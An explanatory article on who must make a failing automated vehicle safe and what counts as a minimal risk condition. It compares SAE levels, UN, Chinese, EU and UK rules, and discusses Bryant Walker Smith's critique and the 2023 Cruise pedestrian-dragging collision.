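# Fallback duty and minimal risk conditions: who must make a failing autonomous system safe, and what "safe" means

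## What are a fallback and a minimal risk condition?

An automated car, train, ship or drone sometimes cannot continue its task, for example because a part breaks or because fog closes in on a vehicle designed only for clear weather. In the response, called the fallback, either a person takes over or the system goes to a state that is safe enough to stay in. Engineers of automated road vehicles call that state a minimal risk condition, and their usual example is a car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on.

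The fallback duty is the obligation to carry out the fallback. This duty may fall on a driver, a company, or a remote operator (a person who controls or supervises the machine from another place). Engineers also say the automated system itself has the duty. Software has no legal obligations, so this can only mean that the designers must make the system able to perform the fallback without help.

Most of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles, and much of it from *J3016* (2021), a taxonomy of driving automation by SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) jointly published a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). In this taxonomy, a "role" is what the design expects of a person or system, regardless of what they actually do.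 A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Use of the taxonomy is voluntary. It can establish who ought to act in a given design, but a legal duty to act has to come from a statute, an approval rule or a contract.

### The operational design domain and the two triggers

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's designers meant it to work, including places, weather, time of day, speed, and kinds of road and traffic. It can be very narrow. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day and along prescribed roads.

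J3016 has two triggers for a fallback. One is a failure, meaning a malfunction in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that keeps the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The other is leaving the operational design domain, which can happen when nothing has broken. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, has the same two triggers. The trigger affects what equipment the car can use during the fallback. A car that leaves its domain because of unexpected snow may still have all its brakes, computers and power, while a car with a failed computer has to perform its fallback with whatever still works.

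ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard on how automated vehicles should bring themselves to a stop, also lists the event in which the system issues a transition demand (a request that a person take over) and the fallback user (the person who must do so) does not respond. This is better read as a fallback going wrong than as a third trigger, since the system already had a reason to make the request.

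The edge of an operational design domain is less sharp than the definition suggests. In an example from SAE, a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane markings reaches a short stretch where they have worn away. It keeps driving by using its digital map or following the vehicle ahead, and asks the person to take over only when the markings later fade for a longer stretch. SAE leaves it to the automated system to determine when a change in conditions calls for a fallback. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, similarly allows a car that only appears to have left its domain, because of a temporary positioning error, to continue once it has confirmed that it is still inside. Failures are also hard to classify. ISO left their detection out of its 2024 standard because, it said, the industry has no general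 agreement on how to sort the many cases.

### The response and the state

Many fallbacks never end in a minimal risk condition. Under SAE J3016, a person who performs the fallback may either resume driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, while an automated system's fallback has only the second outcome. For example, a system built for motorway traffic jams may come upon a crash scene it cannot handle and ask the person to take over. If the person steers around the wreck and continues the trip, the fallback is complete even though the car never reached a minimal risk condition. SAE also treats driving and performing the fallback as separate abilities, so a system can drive well but be unable to perform the fallback.

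SAE International defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition". A person or the automated system may bring the vehicle to this condition after performing the fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip "cannot or should not be continued".

The word "stopped" is fairly new in SAE's definition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an industry paper, quotes SAE's earlier wording, which had only "a condition". The British Standards Institution (BSI) made the same change. Its *Minimal risk condition* (2023) sets out five successive versions of its definition, and the first did not require a stop.

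| Wording | Date | Must the vehicle be stopped? | Risk it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier SAE text, quoted by the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium | in use in 2019 | No | Crash |
| BSI, version 1 | January 2020 | No | Collision |
| BSI, versions 2 and 3 | June and October 2020 | Yes | Crash |
| SAE International, J3016 | April 2021 | Yes | Crash |
| BSI, versions 4 and 5 | March 2022 and April 2023 | Yes | Collision or other loss |
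| ISO, taken from the joint SAE text | July 2024 | Yes | Crash |

Most of these definitions require less than the term "minimal risk condition" implies. Only BSI's first version described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised"; all the others require only that the risk be reduced. The UN's 2026 regulations on automated driving use "mitigated risk condition" instead, which is arguably more accurate. BSI's change from "crash" to "collision or other loss" also matters because a stationary vehicle can do harm without anything hitting it, for instance by blocking an ambulance.

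None of these definitions specifies where the vehicle should stop. SAE allows anything from stopping in the current path of travel to driving back to the depot. In BSI's examples, a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road pulls on to the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop at once. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the work on the UN's vehicle regulations. Text proposed for its *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the expected end state as a full stop with the parking brake on, but notes that the requirements do not specify this. Possible stopping places include the lane, the shoulder and the nearest parking spot. People disagree about whether a stop in a live traffic lane counts as a minimal risk condition, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explained.

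The minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. ISO describes its aim as stopping in the safest achievable way, which is often not the quickest. It may break traffic rules if that lowers the risk, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the automated system cannot return itself to normal operation. A car that waits out a temporary change in conditions while still inside its operational design domain is driving normally, not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

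### Five parts of the fallback duty

"Who has the fallback duty?" sounds like one question, but the work divides into five parts, and they need not all fall to the same holder:

1. noticing that the system needs a fallback;
2. deciding what to do;
3. doing it;
4. reaching the end state;
5. looking after the system until someone recovers it.

SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, using the example of a person who hears a telephone ring without having watched it. A fallback user only has to be receptive. The user is expected to feel the car pull to one side and act if a front tyre bursts, but not to notice if the glass drops out of a door mirror. An automated system that does all the driving has to monitor its own performance the whole time.

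The main decision is where to stop. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium distinguishes parking the vehicle out of traffic from stopping it in its path. It prefers parking, but a broken axle or a flooded road can make that impossible. In 2019 the consortium wanted standards bodies to develop criteria for when a vehicle should stop in its path instead of parking, which suggests that the industry had not yet agreed on any.

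During the fallback, a system may run at reduced speed, in what SAE calls "limp-home mode", and may temporarily leave its operational design domain. If an event disables the automated driving system completely, SAE and ISO rely on a separate vehicle function, the failure mitigation strategy, to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path. They do not count this as a fallback by the automated system, because that system can no longer act.

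A vehicle can respond correctly to a failure and still not reach the right state. The consortium describes a driverless vehicle that loses its main power supply in stop-and-go traffic. It should leave the lane and park, but traffic may keep it from reaching the side of the road before its reserve power runs out. The vehicle then stops in traffic, even though its decision was sound and it had started to carry it out. A rule that requires someone to attempt a safe stop is therefore weaker than one that requires them to achieve it.

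ISO uses the term "standstill management" for the actions that keep a stopped vehicle in its minimal risk condition, and the consortium adds that these should not depend on the vehicle still having power. Someone also has to talk to the police, help the passengers and fetch a tow truck. SAE lists work of this kind under "fleet operations", outside its definition of the fallback. For self-parking cars, the European Commission requires the operating manual to designate the responsible people, document every role and include strategies for unexpected incidents.

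SAE illustrates nearly all of this with the example of a driverless vehicle in a city centre. After a failure, the vehicle switches on its hazard flashers, moves to the shoulder, parks and automatically summons emergency assistance. The automated system does everything up to and including that call, after which the duty passes to humans.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers prepare machines for failure in two broad ways. In a fail-safe design, the failure itself leads to a safe state without anyone having to act. An example is a parking brake that stays clamped when the power goes out. A fail-operational design keeps working after the failure, at least well enough to reach a safe state. Two of SAE's examples fit this description: a car that uses a backup power source to reach a minimal risk condition when its main electrical supply fails, and a car that switches to a redundant computing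 module when one fails.

Whether a machine can rely on a fail-safe halt depends largely on whether it is safe to stop wherever it happens to be. BSI's slow shuttle can almost rely on one. A car at motorway speed cannot, and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium asks that a vehicle capable of about 120 kilometres per hour keep enough power in reserve to slow to a complete, controlled stop. Cutting a drone's motors in the air does not put it in a safe state. Redundancy adds cost and weight, but the consortium notes that a vehicle with enough duplicate parts may be able to finish its trip after a failure, perhaps more slowly or only on certain roads.

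### How each sector grades automation

SAE's levels 0 to 5 grade a road vehicle's automation by how the design divides the driving and the fallback between person and system. From level 4 up, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help. Rail's grades of automation, 0 to 4, measure how much of the running of a train has passed from staff to equipment. At grade 0 a driver works by sight, and at grade 4 the train needs nobody on board. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, has four degrees of autonomy for ships, based on how far control has moved from the crew on board to people ashore or to the ship's own systems. Drones have no single scale, and regulators tend to sort flights by risk instead. The same number means different things in different schemes, so a level 4 car is not equivalent to a grade 4 train.

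AI agents have no settled scale either. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, a company's database or a payment service. Unlike a vehicle, it has no speed or lane, but halting it midway does not undo anything it has already sent, paid or deleted.

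## Who must act when automated driving fails?

Who holds the fallback duty in a car depends first on how much of the driving its designers left to a person. SAE International's levels describe that division, and regulators at the UN, in China and in Europe have written legal rules that divide the driving in much the same way. Their rules differ most on cases when a car prompts a person to take over and the person doesn't respond.

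### The holder at each SAE level

| SAE level | Who drives while the feature is on | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The driver, with or without assistance | The driver |
| 3 | The automated system, within its operational design domain | The fallback user, when the system asks or the vehicle plainly fails |
| 4 | The automated system, within its operational design domain | The automated system |
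| 5 | The automated system, wherever a person could drive | The automated system |

A level 2 car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver still has to watch the road and correct the car when necessary. If the system fails, the driver carries on driving. The UN's rules for such systems, reproduced in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, make the driver responsible for control at all times, even when the system switches off unexpectedly.

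At level 3 the person may stop watching, and SAE calls them the fallback-ready user. Connected Automated Driving's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), a vocabulary entry based on SAE's text, requires the user to be qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive. (DDT stands for dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving.) Someone who takes on even part of the driving becomes the driver. SAE also allows for a remote fallback-ready user, who is not in the car.

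Levels 4 and 5 assume no such person. Everyone on board can be asleep, or the vehicle can be empty.

The April 2021 edition of J3016 sets out this scheme and still appears to be current. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, cited it as an established standard in comments to the US road-safety regulator in February 2026.

### Why a level 3 car that pulls over is still level 3

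Some level 3 cars can sometimes perform the fallback themselves. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* gives the example of a feature that pulls over when there is a clear shoulder but needs the person when there is none. To count as level 4, a feature has to reach a minimal risk condition without help everywhere in its operational design domain.

Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, put the question to a contributor to the standard, who gave the example of a car that fails on a bridge without shoulders. Because the car might fail there, the person has to be available for the whole trip, even if the car could handle nearly every other failure alone. The interviewee also rejected labels such as "level 2-plus". On this view, a manufacturer cannot claim that its car does all the driving and also tell the driver to keep watching in case it makes a mistake.

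The same interview shows that a level 3 car must do more than the table suggests. A user who is reading cannot respond to a hazard one second away, so the car must handle anything urgent itself before handing over to the user, who then either drives on or gets the vehicle off the road.

If the user never responds, J3016 leaves the case to the vehicle's failure mitigation strategy, so strictly speaking nobody has performed the fallback. Regulators, however, require the automated system to make the stop, and they won't approve the car unless it can. In the rules that follow, a level 3 fallback is the person's duty first, then the system's if the person does nothing.

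### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. It lets the driver stop supervising, which makes these systems level 3. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, mistakenly lists it under driver assistance. The regulation first applied only up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

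The sequence depends on a driver who can respond, so the car has to check for one throughout the trip. It monitors whether the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and looks for signs of alertness such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it has not found at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it warns the driver. If the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

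Other transition demands come from the road or the car, and their timing depends on the cause. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the car must issue the demand early enough that it could still stop before the exit if the driver didn't respond. For a system failure or an unplanned event, such as roadworks missing from the map, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

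After a demand for the driver to take over, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless traffic requires it. The demand starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must escalate and include something the driver can feel, such as a tug on the seat belt or a brief jolt of the brakes.

If the driver does not take control, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally in its own lane, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. Once stopped, the car may not drive off without a person's input, and the driver cannot switch the feature on again until the engine has been restarted.

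The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, and a manufacturer may allow more. It is meant to brake at less than 4 m/s² so that traffic behind has time to react. In a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder.

At the maximum speed of 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres each second. If it holds that speed for the full ten seconds, it covers about 361 metres before it starts to brake. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. At 4 m/s², that is 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 163 metres.

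| Time since the demand | What happens | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Transition demand starts | 0 m |
| 4 s | Latest moment for escalation | 144 m |
| 10 s | Earliest start of the minimal risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
| 19 s | Standstill, if braking at 4 m/s² throughout | 524 m |

So a car with an unresponsive driver needs more than half a kilometre to stop. Gentler braking lengthens that distance, and at 2 m/s² the braking alone takes 326 metres. The car may well slow down during the ten seconds, which would shorten the distance. At the old limit of 60 km/h, the same calculation gives about 201 metres.

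These distances are also why a level 3 car needs backup equipment even though a person has the first duty. If a failed sensor or computer triggered the transition demand, the car has to keep its lane for 19 seconds with whatever still works. The ten seconds are a legal minimum, not a measurement of how quickly people can take over.

### The two classes in the UN's 2026 rules

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which extend beyond lane keeping to any feature that does all the driving within an operational design domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. It relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and documented argument that the system is safe than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

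The texts share their technical requirements but belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Regulation 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to turn into domestic rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that both countries voted for Regulation 26 on 24 June, as did the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom.

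Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the text on 30 July and gave them six months to do so. The estimate of about a month in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* was therefore too early for this regulation.

Both regulations divide automated driving system features (ADSF) into ADSF-1, which rely on a fallback user, and ADSF-2, which do not. This is close to SAE's line between levels 3 and 4, but the regulations don't use SAE's level numbers. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the official proposals by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 system prompts the user to take over and checks that the user is ready before it transfers control. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to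 what the UN texts call a mitigated risk condition. An ADSF-2 has no fallback user to prompt, so it must reach that condition by itself after a disabling failure or when it leaves its design domain.

The class also affects how a car may respond to a police officer's signal. Under UNECE's draft guidance, an ADSF-1 may respond by handing control to the fallback user. An ADSF-2 needs another method, and an earlier draft held by GlobalAutoRegs mentions remote intervention or letting the officer drive.

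One draft of the guidance implied that the two classes did not have to reach equally safe end states. At a meeting in April, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed a correction that would require both classes, after leaving the design domain, to aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. Negotiators at the meeting also dropped a passage about how the classes' fallbacks differ and left the subject for the next phase of work because, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the group had not fully explored it.

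The rules for the handover are also unfinished. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a series of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The most important would require an ADSF-1 that does not have enough time for a safe handover to go straight to a mitigated risk condition instead of handing control to the user. The sponsors' decision to propose this suggests that the approved text could be read as allowing a car to pass control to someone who isn't ready.

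Their other proposals fill in steps that UN Regulation 157 already spells out for lane keeping, along with some that are new:

- An advance notice telling the user to get ready would not count as the start of the handover. The approved text does not clearly define when the handover starts.
- The car would suspend any films or games that it offers only while the automated feature is driving.
- Control would pass gradually, and the car could take some of it back if the user was handling the vehicle unsafely.
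- A hand on the steering wheel would no longer be proof of readiness. The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls, look at the relevant parts of the road and mirrors, and respond appropriately to the handover.
- If the user was still not engaged when the available time ran out, the car would cancel the handover, explain why, and bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

The summaries refer to "the time available for transition" without giving a number of seconds. Leaving the time open suits rules that must cover both slow shuttles and motorway lorries, but it gives the fallback user less certainty than the ten seconds in Regulation 157.

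The role of remote helpers is also unsettled. In October the United Kingdom divided remote support into four kinds: switching a feature off, watching over a fleet, giving the system information while it drives, and driving the vehicle from elsewhere. It suggested, GlobalAutoRegs reports, that new requirements might be needed for a vehicle that expects remote support and doesn't get it. It also asked what obligations remain after the vehicle has reached a mitigated risk condition. US carmakers had raised a practical version of that question in February, when the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to the draft's requirement that a vehicle stay where it was after a collision unless a road-safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance said this seemed to assume that an agent would arrive quickly, which is not the case in much of the United States.

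### China

China has gone furthest in writing the system's backup duty into a binding standard. Cheng (2026) reported in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that GB 44721:2026 is the country's first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 systems. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. The Chinese levels broadly parallel SAE's, according to the reference list *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

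Under the Chinese rule, as under the UN rules, the fallback user of a level 3 system has the first duty to act. If the user fails to take over, the system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the car must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop safely at the roadside, out of the way of traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. The user may still intervene but cannot reactivate the feature until the powertrain has been restarted. The Chinese rule is much stricter than UN Regulation 157, which allows the same kind of car to stop in its lane.

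When the ministry published its draft in February, Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that the pull-over requirement was the main tightening of the rules. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026) observed that it would bring Chinese level 3 cars closer to SAE's level 4, which seems right. The car on the bridge without shoulders is level 3 in SAE's scheme because it may need a person there, but under the Chinese standard it must be able to stop even there, if only in its lane. China's requirements for level 4 are similar. The main difference is that a level 4 system has no user to ask first, though it may also choose a "safe area" away from the road's edge.

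### The European Union

The EU uses UN Regulation 157 for level 3 cars and has its own rules for vehicles that need no driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. When such a vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain, or a failure prevents it from driving, the automated system must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without needing a person to act first.

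The manufacturer's safety concept may still include an operator on board or a "remote intervention operator" outside the vehicle. Either can order a minimal risk manoeuvre or approve a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator can also ask the system to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may not drive, so the automated system does all the driving even when a person has decided where the vehicle should go. The vehicle must also give passengers a way to request a stop.

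This makes the EU's remote operator quite different from SAE's remote fallback-ready user, whose role is to take over the driving. An advantage of the EU's arrangement is that the vehicle should still be able to stop if the connection drops, because stopping doesn't depend on the operator. Passengers would lose the operator's help, though. Where a remote operator is part of the safety concept, the vehicle must have cameras inside and out, a way for passengers to call the operator, and doors the operator can open remotely.

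The ban on human driving has one exception. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, a person may drive the vehicle manually at up to 6 km/h, including by remote control from within ten metres with the vehicle in direct sight. A technician at the kerb can therefore move a stranded shuttle, but an operator in a distant control room can only request a manoeuvre that the vehicle performs itself.

The European Commission limits deceleration during the manoeuvre to 4 m/s², the same ceiling as in UN Regulation 157, again with an exception for severe failures. It sets a lower general limit of 2.4 m/s² for vehicles whose passengers may be standing, but accepts that an emergency may justify exceeding it. A shuttle travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 24 metres at the higher limit and about 40 metres at the lower one. Designers of shuttles that carry standing passengers therefore have to weigh the risk of falls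 on board against the risk of a longer stopping distance.

The regulation requires a self-check by the automated system, confirmation by an operator, or both to establish that the cause has gone before the vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition. It therefore allows software that stopped because of a fault to clear itself to drive again, which neither UN Regulation 157 nor the Chinese level 3 rule permits. Self-clearance makes sense for an empty vehicle that paused in a rainstorm, but it is harder to defend for an intermittent sensor fault, where a self-check may pass only because the fault is absent at that moment.

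All of this concerns vehicle approval. Each member state keeps the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic, so the legal duties of a transport company or its staff can differ between countries. For self-parking cars, the European Commission settled in March 2026 that the manufacturer alone is responsible for meeting the technical requirements, even if others help deploy or run the system.

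### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts from legal responsibility instead of engineering. Its single test for self-driving is whether a vehicle can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the vehicle continuing to meet that test. Most of the Act still needs detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

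The Act divides journeys by whether they need a "user-in-charge", meaning someone in the vehicle who is in a position to take the controls but is not using them. If a journey needs no such person, a licensed operator must oversee it. The operator must be an organisation that has shown it is fit for the job, and its responsibilities include detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act thus makes an organisation legally responsible for the duty that SAE gives to the automated system at level 4. The operator can lose its licence, and the company behind the vehicle can also face penalties.

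A user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but not for matters such as insurance. If the car issues a transition demand, it must keep driving safely and legally while giving the person enough time to prepare and take control. When that period ends, the user-in-charge loses this immunity and becomes answerable as a driver, whether or not they have touched the controls.

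The car must also be able to deal safely with a person who does not respond. During those last seconds, the law treats the unresponsive person as the driver, but only the car is acting to stop itself, so the two senses of "duty" apply to different parties.

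## When is a stopped car at minimal risk?

Under the rules on automated cars, a fallback ends with the car stopped, which could mean in a parking bay or in the middle lane of a motorway at night. SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition can cover both. Bryant Walker Smith, an American law professor, argued in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that this breadth undermines the levels of automation.

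### How level 3 disappears

Under J3016, the condition that a level 4 or 5 car reaches varies with the road, the weather and the type and extent of the system's own failure. A less capable system therefore has an easier target. Smith's argument runs as follows:

1. A level 4 system can always reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help.
2. The minimal risk condition is whatever state that system can reach in its current circumstances.
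3. A car that can only brake to a halt in its lane therefore reaches its minimal risk condition every time it does so.
4. Every car that reliably stops when the person does not respond is therefore level 4, and level 3 is empty.

This conclusion contradicts how engineers use the levels. Their standard example of a level 3 car is one that stops if the driver ignores its request to take over, but does not consistently reach the shoulder. UN Regulation 157 allows such a car.

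J3016's definition also says that the stop should reduce the risk of a crash, which step 2 leaves out. But a car halted in the fast lane would still qualify, because almost any controlled stop is less dangerous than a moving car that nobody is driving.

### Attainable and expected conditions

Smith splits the term in two. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and its surroundings. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the same limits, except those of the driving system.

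He applies the two terms to three level 4 cars that all end up stopped in a traffic lane with their hazard lights on, calling for help.

| Event | Attainable condition | Expected condition | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road for all vehicles | Stop in lane | Stop in lane | No |
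| The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

If the driveshaft is broken or the road is blocked, even a perfect driving system could do no better than stop where it is. After the deer strike, the car can still move and the shoulder is free, but the system cannot detect whether the path to the shoulder is clear. The system has failed, because a working one would have reached the shoulder.

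Smith doesn't think such a failure necessarily deserves blame. A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane. But engineers can give a car spare sensors, which they can't do for a human, so it is reasonable to record when the sensors they chose were not enough.

The expected condition adds a minimum standard that J3016 lacks. The car should stop outside the active traffic lanes unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. This standard is the same at every level, but the person is expected to meet it at level 3 and the system at level 4. A level 3 car that stops in its lane with an unresponsive driver has reached only its attainable condition, so it remains level 3. A manufacturer cannot lower the standard by building a worse system. A car with too little backup power to reach the shoulder fails the standard, because it is still expected to stop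 there.

China's new standard comes close to such a floor because it allows an in-lane stop only when a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. But this exception seems to cover failures of the driving system itself, which Smith would count against the system. The standard also makes the roadside the target for level 3 systems, whereas Smith would leave the task of getting there to the person.

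### Where does the driving system end?

Smith raises the main objection himself. His scheme requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is hard to say which side of that line should include a part such as a brake actuator (the device that turns an electronic command into braking force). The answer might depend on whether an ordinary car would have the same part, but that test fails for a vehicle designed from the start to drive itself, whose systems are all closely integrated.

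In 2019 the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium published a list of failures that can test the objection. A broken axle clearly belongs to the vehicle and a large-scale conflict between redundant sensors to the driving system. A swarm of insects that blinds several sensors at once is less obvious, because the cause is outside the car. Smith's deer strike suggests classifying the failure by which part has stopped working, in this case the sensors. Similarly, bad weather such as fog exposes a limit of the driving system if a careful human could drive slowly through it, and a limit of the surroundings if nobody could.

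The consortium's case of an actuator that does not carry out its command has no such answer. In a converted passenger car, this might count as a vehicle fault and excuse an in-lane stop. In a shuttle with no steering wheel or pedals, the same part receives commands only from the driving system, so its failure might count as a fault of that system. A manufacturer allowed to decide which parts belong to the vehicle and which to the driving system could also lower its target by assigning weak components to the vehicle.

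Smith replies that J3016 already separates the driving system from the vehicle, since it assigns the failure mitigation strategy to the vehicle. That is true, but under his proposal the distinction would also help decide whether a feature had done what its level requires, which could matter in court. Regulators could reduce the problem by having each manufacturer list the parts of its driving system before approval.

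The objection does not undermine his main argument. Wherever one draws the line, a car designed to stop only in its lane fails to reach the expected minimal risk condition on an ordinary road with a clear shoulder, even when every part is working.

### How standards rank stopping places

Smith had also proposed a hierarchy of stopping places. His examples, in order, are stopping in place, an active lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a car park and the front of a hospital emergency department. The last could apply when the person most at risk is a sick passenger.

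The consortium's ranking has only two steps, with parking out of traffic above stopping in the car's path. It accepts the lower step in these situations:

- Heavy, slow traffic keeps the car from reaching the roadside.
- A severe failure affects the car's movement, sensors, power or cybersecurity.
- Damage from a crash leaves the car unable to move out of traffic.
- Sudden extreme weather or a flooded road makes it impossible to continue.
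- An obstruction blocks the road, and the shoulder is also blocked or unavailable.

The consortium and Smith would judge some of these stops differently. When redundant sensors contradict one another, the consortium counts a controlled stop in the lane as a minimal risk condition. Smith would say that the system had missed its expected condition if there was a shoulder to reach. The consortium's list covers when an in-lane stop is acceptable, but not whether a better system would have avoided it.

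The ranking excludes stops made when a passenger presses an emergency button because of a fire in the cabin or a threat of violence. The consortium does not count such a stop as a fallback, so by its definition the car has not reached a minimal risk condition.

ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) divides the manoeuvres that lead to a stop into traffic-lane stops and road-shoulder stops. It sets detailed requirements and tests for the two simplest types, both of which end in a traffic lane. In a Type 1 "straight stop" the car essentially just brakes, while in a Type 2 "in-lane stop" it also steers to stay within its lane. The two may end in the same place on a straight road, but a car that can only brake may drift out of its lane on a bend.

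The system is supposed to choose the type of manoeuvre that best suits the state of the vehicle and the traffic, and the standard lets it change type during the manoeuvre. A car heading for the shoulder could therefore stop in its lane instead if it lost another sensor on the way. Collision avoidance runs separately and in parallel, so a car performing a minimal risk manoeuvre should still brake for a pedestrian.

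Even a car stopped on the shoulder may block an ambulance, since ISO defines the shoulder both as a place for vehicles in trouble and as a way for emergency vehicles to get past congestion. BSI notes that the form of the minimal risk condition depends heavily on the operational design domain, so a single ranking for all vehicles is unlikely to work.

A ranking of places also leaves out the journey to the place and the length of the stay. The total risk of a stop is roughly

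*total risk = risk of getting there + (risk per minute of standing there × minutes until someone moves the car)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping in a lane carries 2 units of risk per minute, stopping on the shoulder carries 0.2 per minute, and crossing to the shoulder with damaged sensors adds 5 units. The total risks are equal when 2*t* = 5 + 0.2*t*, or after about 2.8 minutes. If help will arrive sooner than that, the car should stay in the lane; otherwise, it should cross. A ranking of stopping places accounts only for the risk per minute, and omits the risk of reaching each place and the time spent there. In San Francisco, one robotaxi company got into trouble over the risk of moving to a stopping place, and another over how long its cars stayed stopped.

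### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, said the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7 mph. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash data for Cruise, put the top speed at 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

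Cruise told the US road-safety regulator in its November 2023 recall report that the driving system had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. Moving out of traffic can be sensible after a side impact, but a car should not move at all after a person has gone under it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that determined whether the car pulled over or stayed where it was.

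When the car caused this harm, it was doing what the usual ranking of stopping places recommends. It could still drive, so the consortium's preference for parking would have favored pulling over to the roadside. The system underestimated the risk of getting there because it had not located the pedestrian.

Smith's scheme handles the case better. His floor has an exception for when the surroundings prevent the car from leaving the lane, and a person under the car is surely a reason to stay. The expected condition was therefore a stop in the lane, which the car had already reached before a failure in its driving system made it move again.

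The obvious remedy is a rule that a car should stay still after a collision. The European Commission's 2026 rules for self-parking cars come close to this by requiring a car that recognises it has been damaged to go directly to the minimal risk condition. Stopping at once is rarely dangerous for these cars because they are in a car park and travel at no more than 30 km/h, from which braking at 4 m/s² takes less than nine metres.

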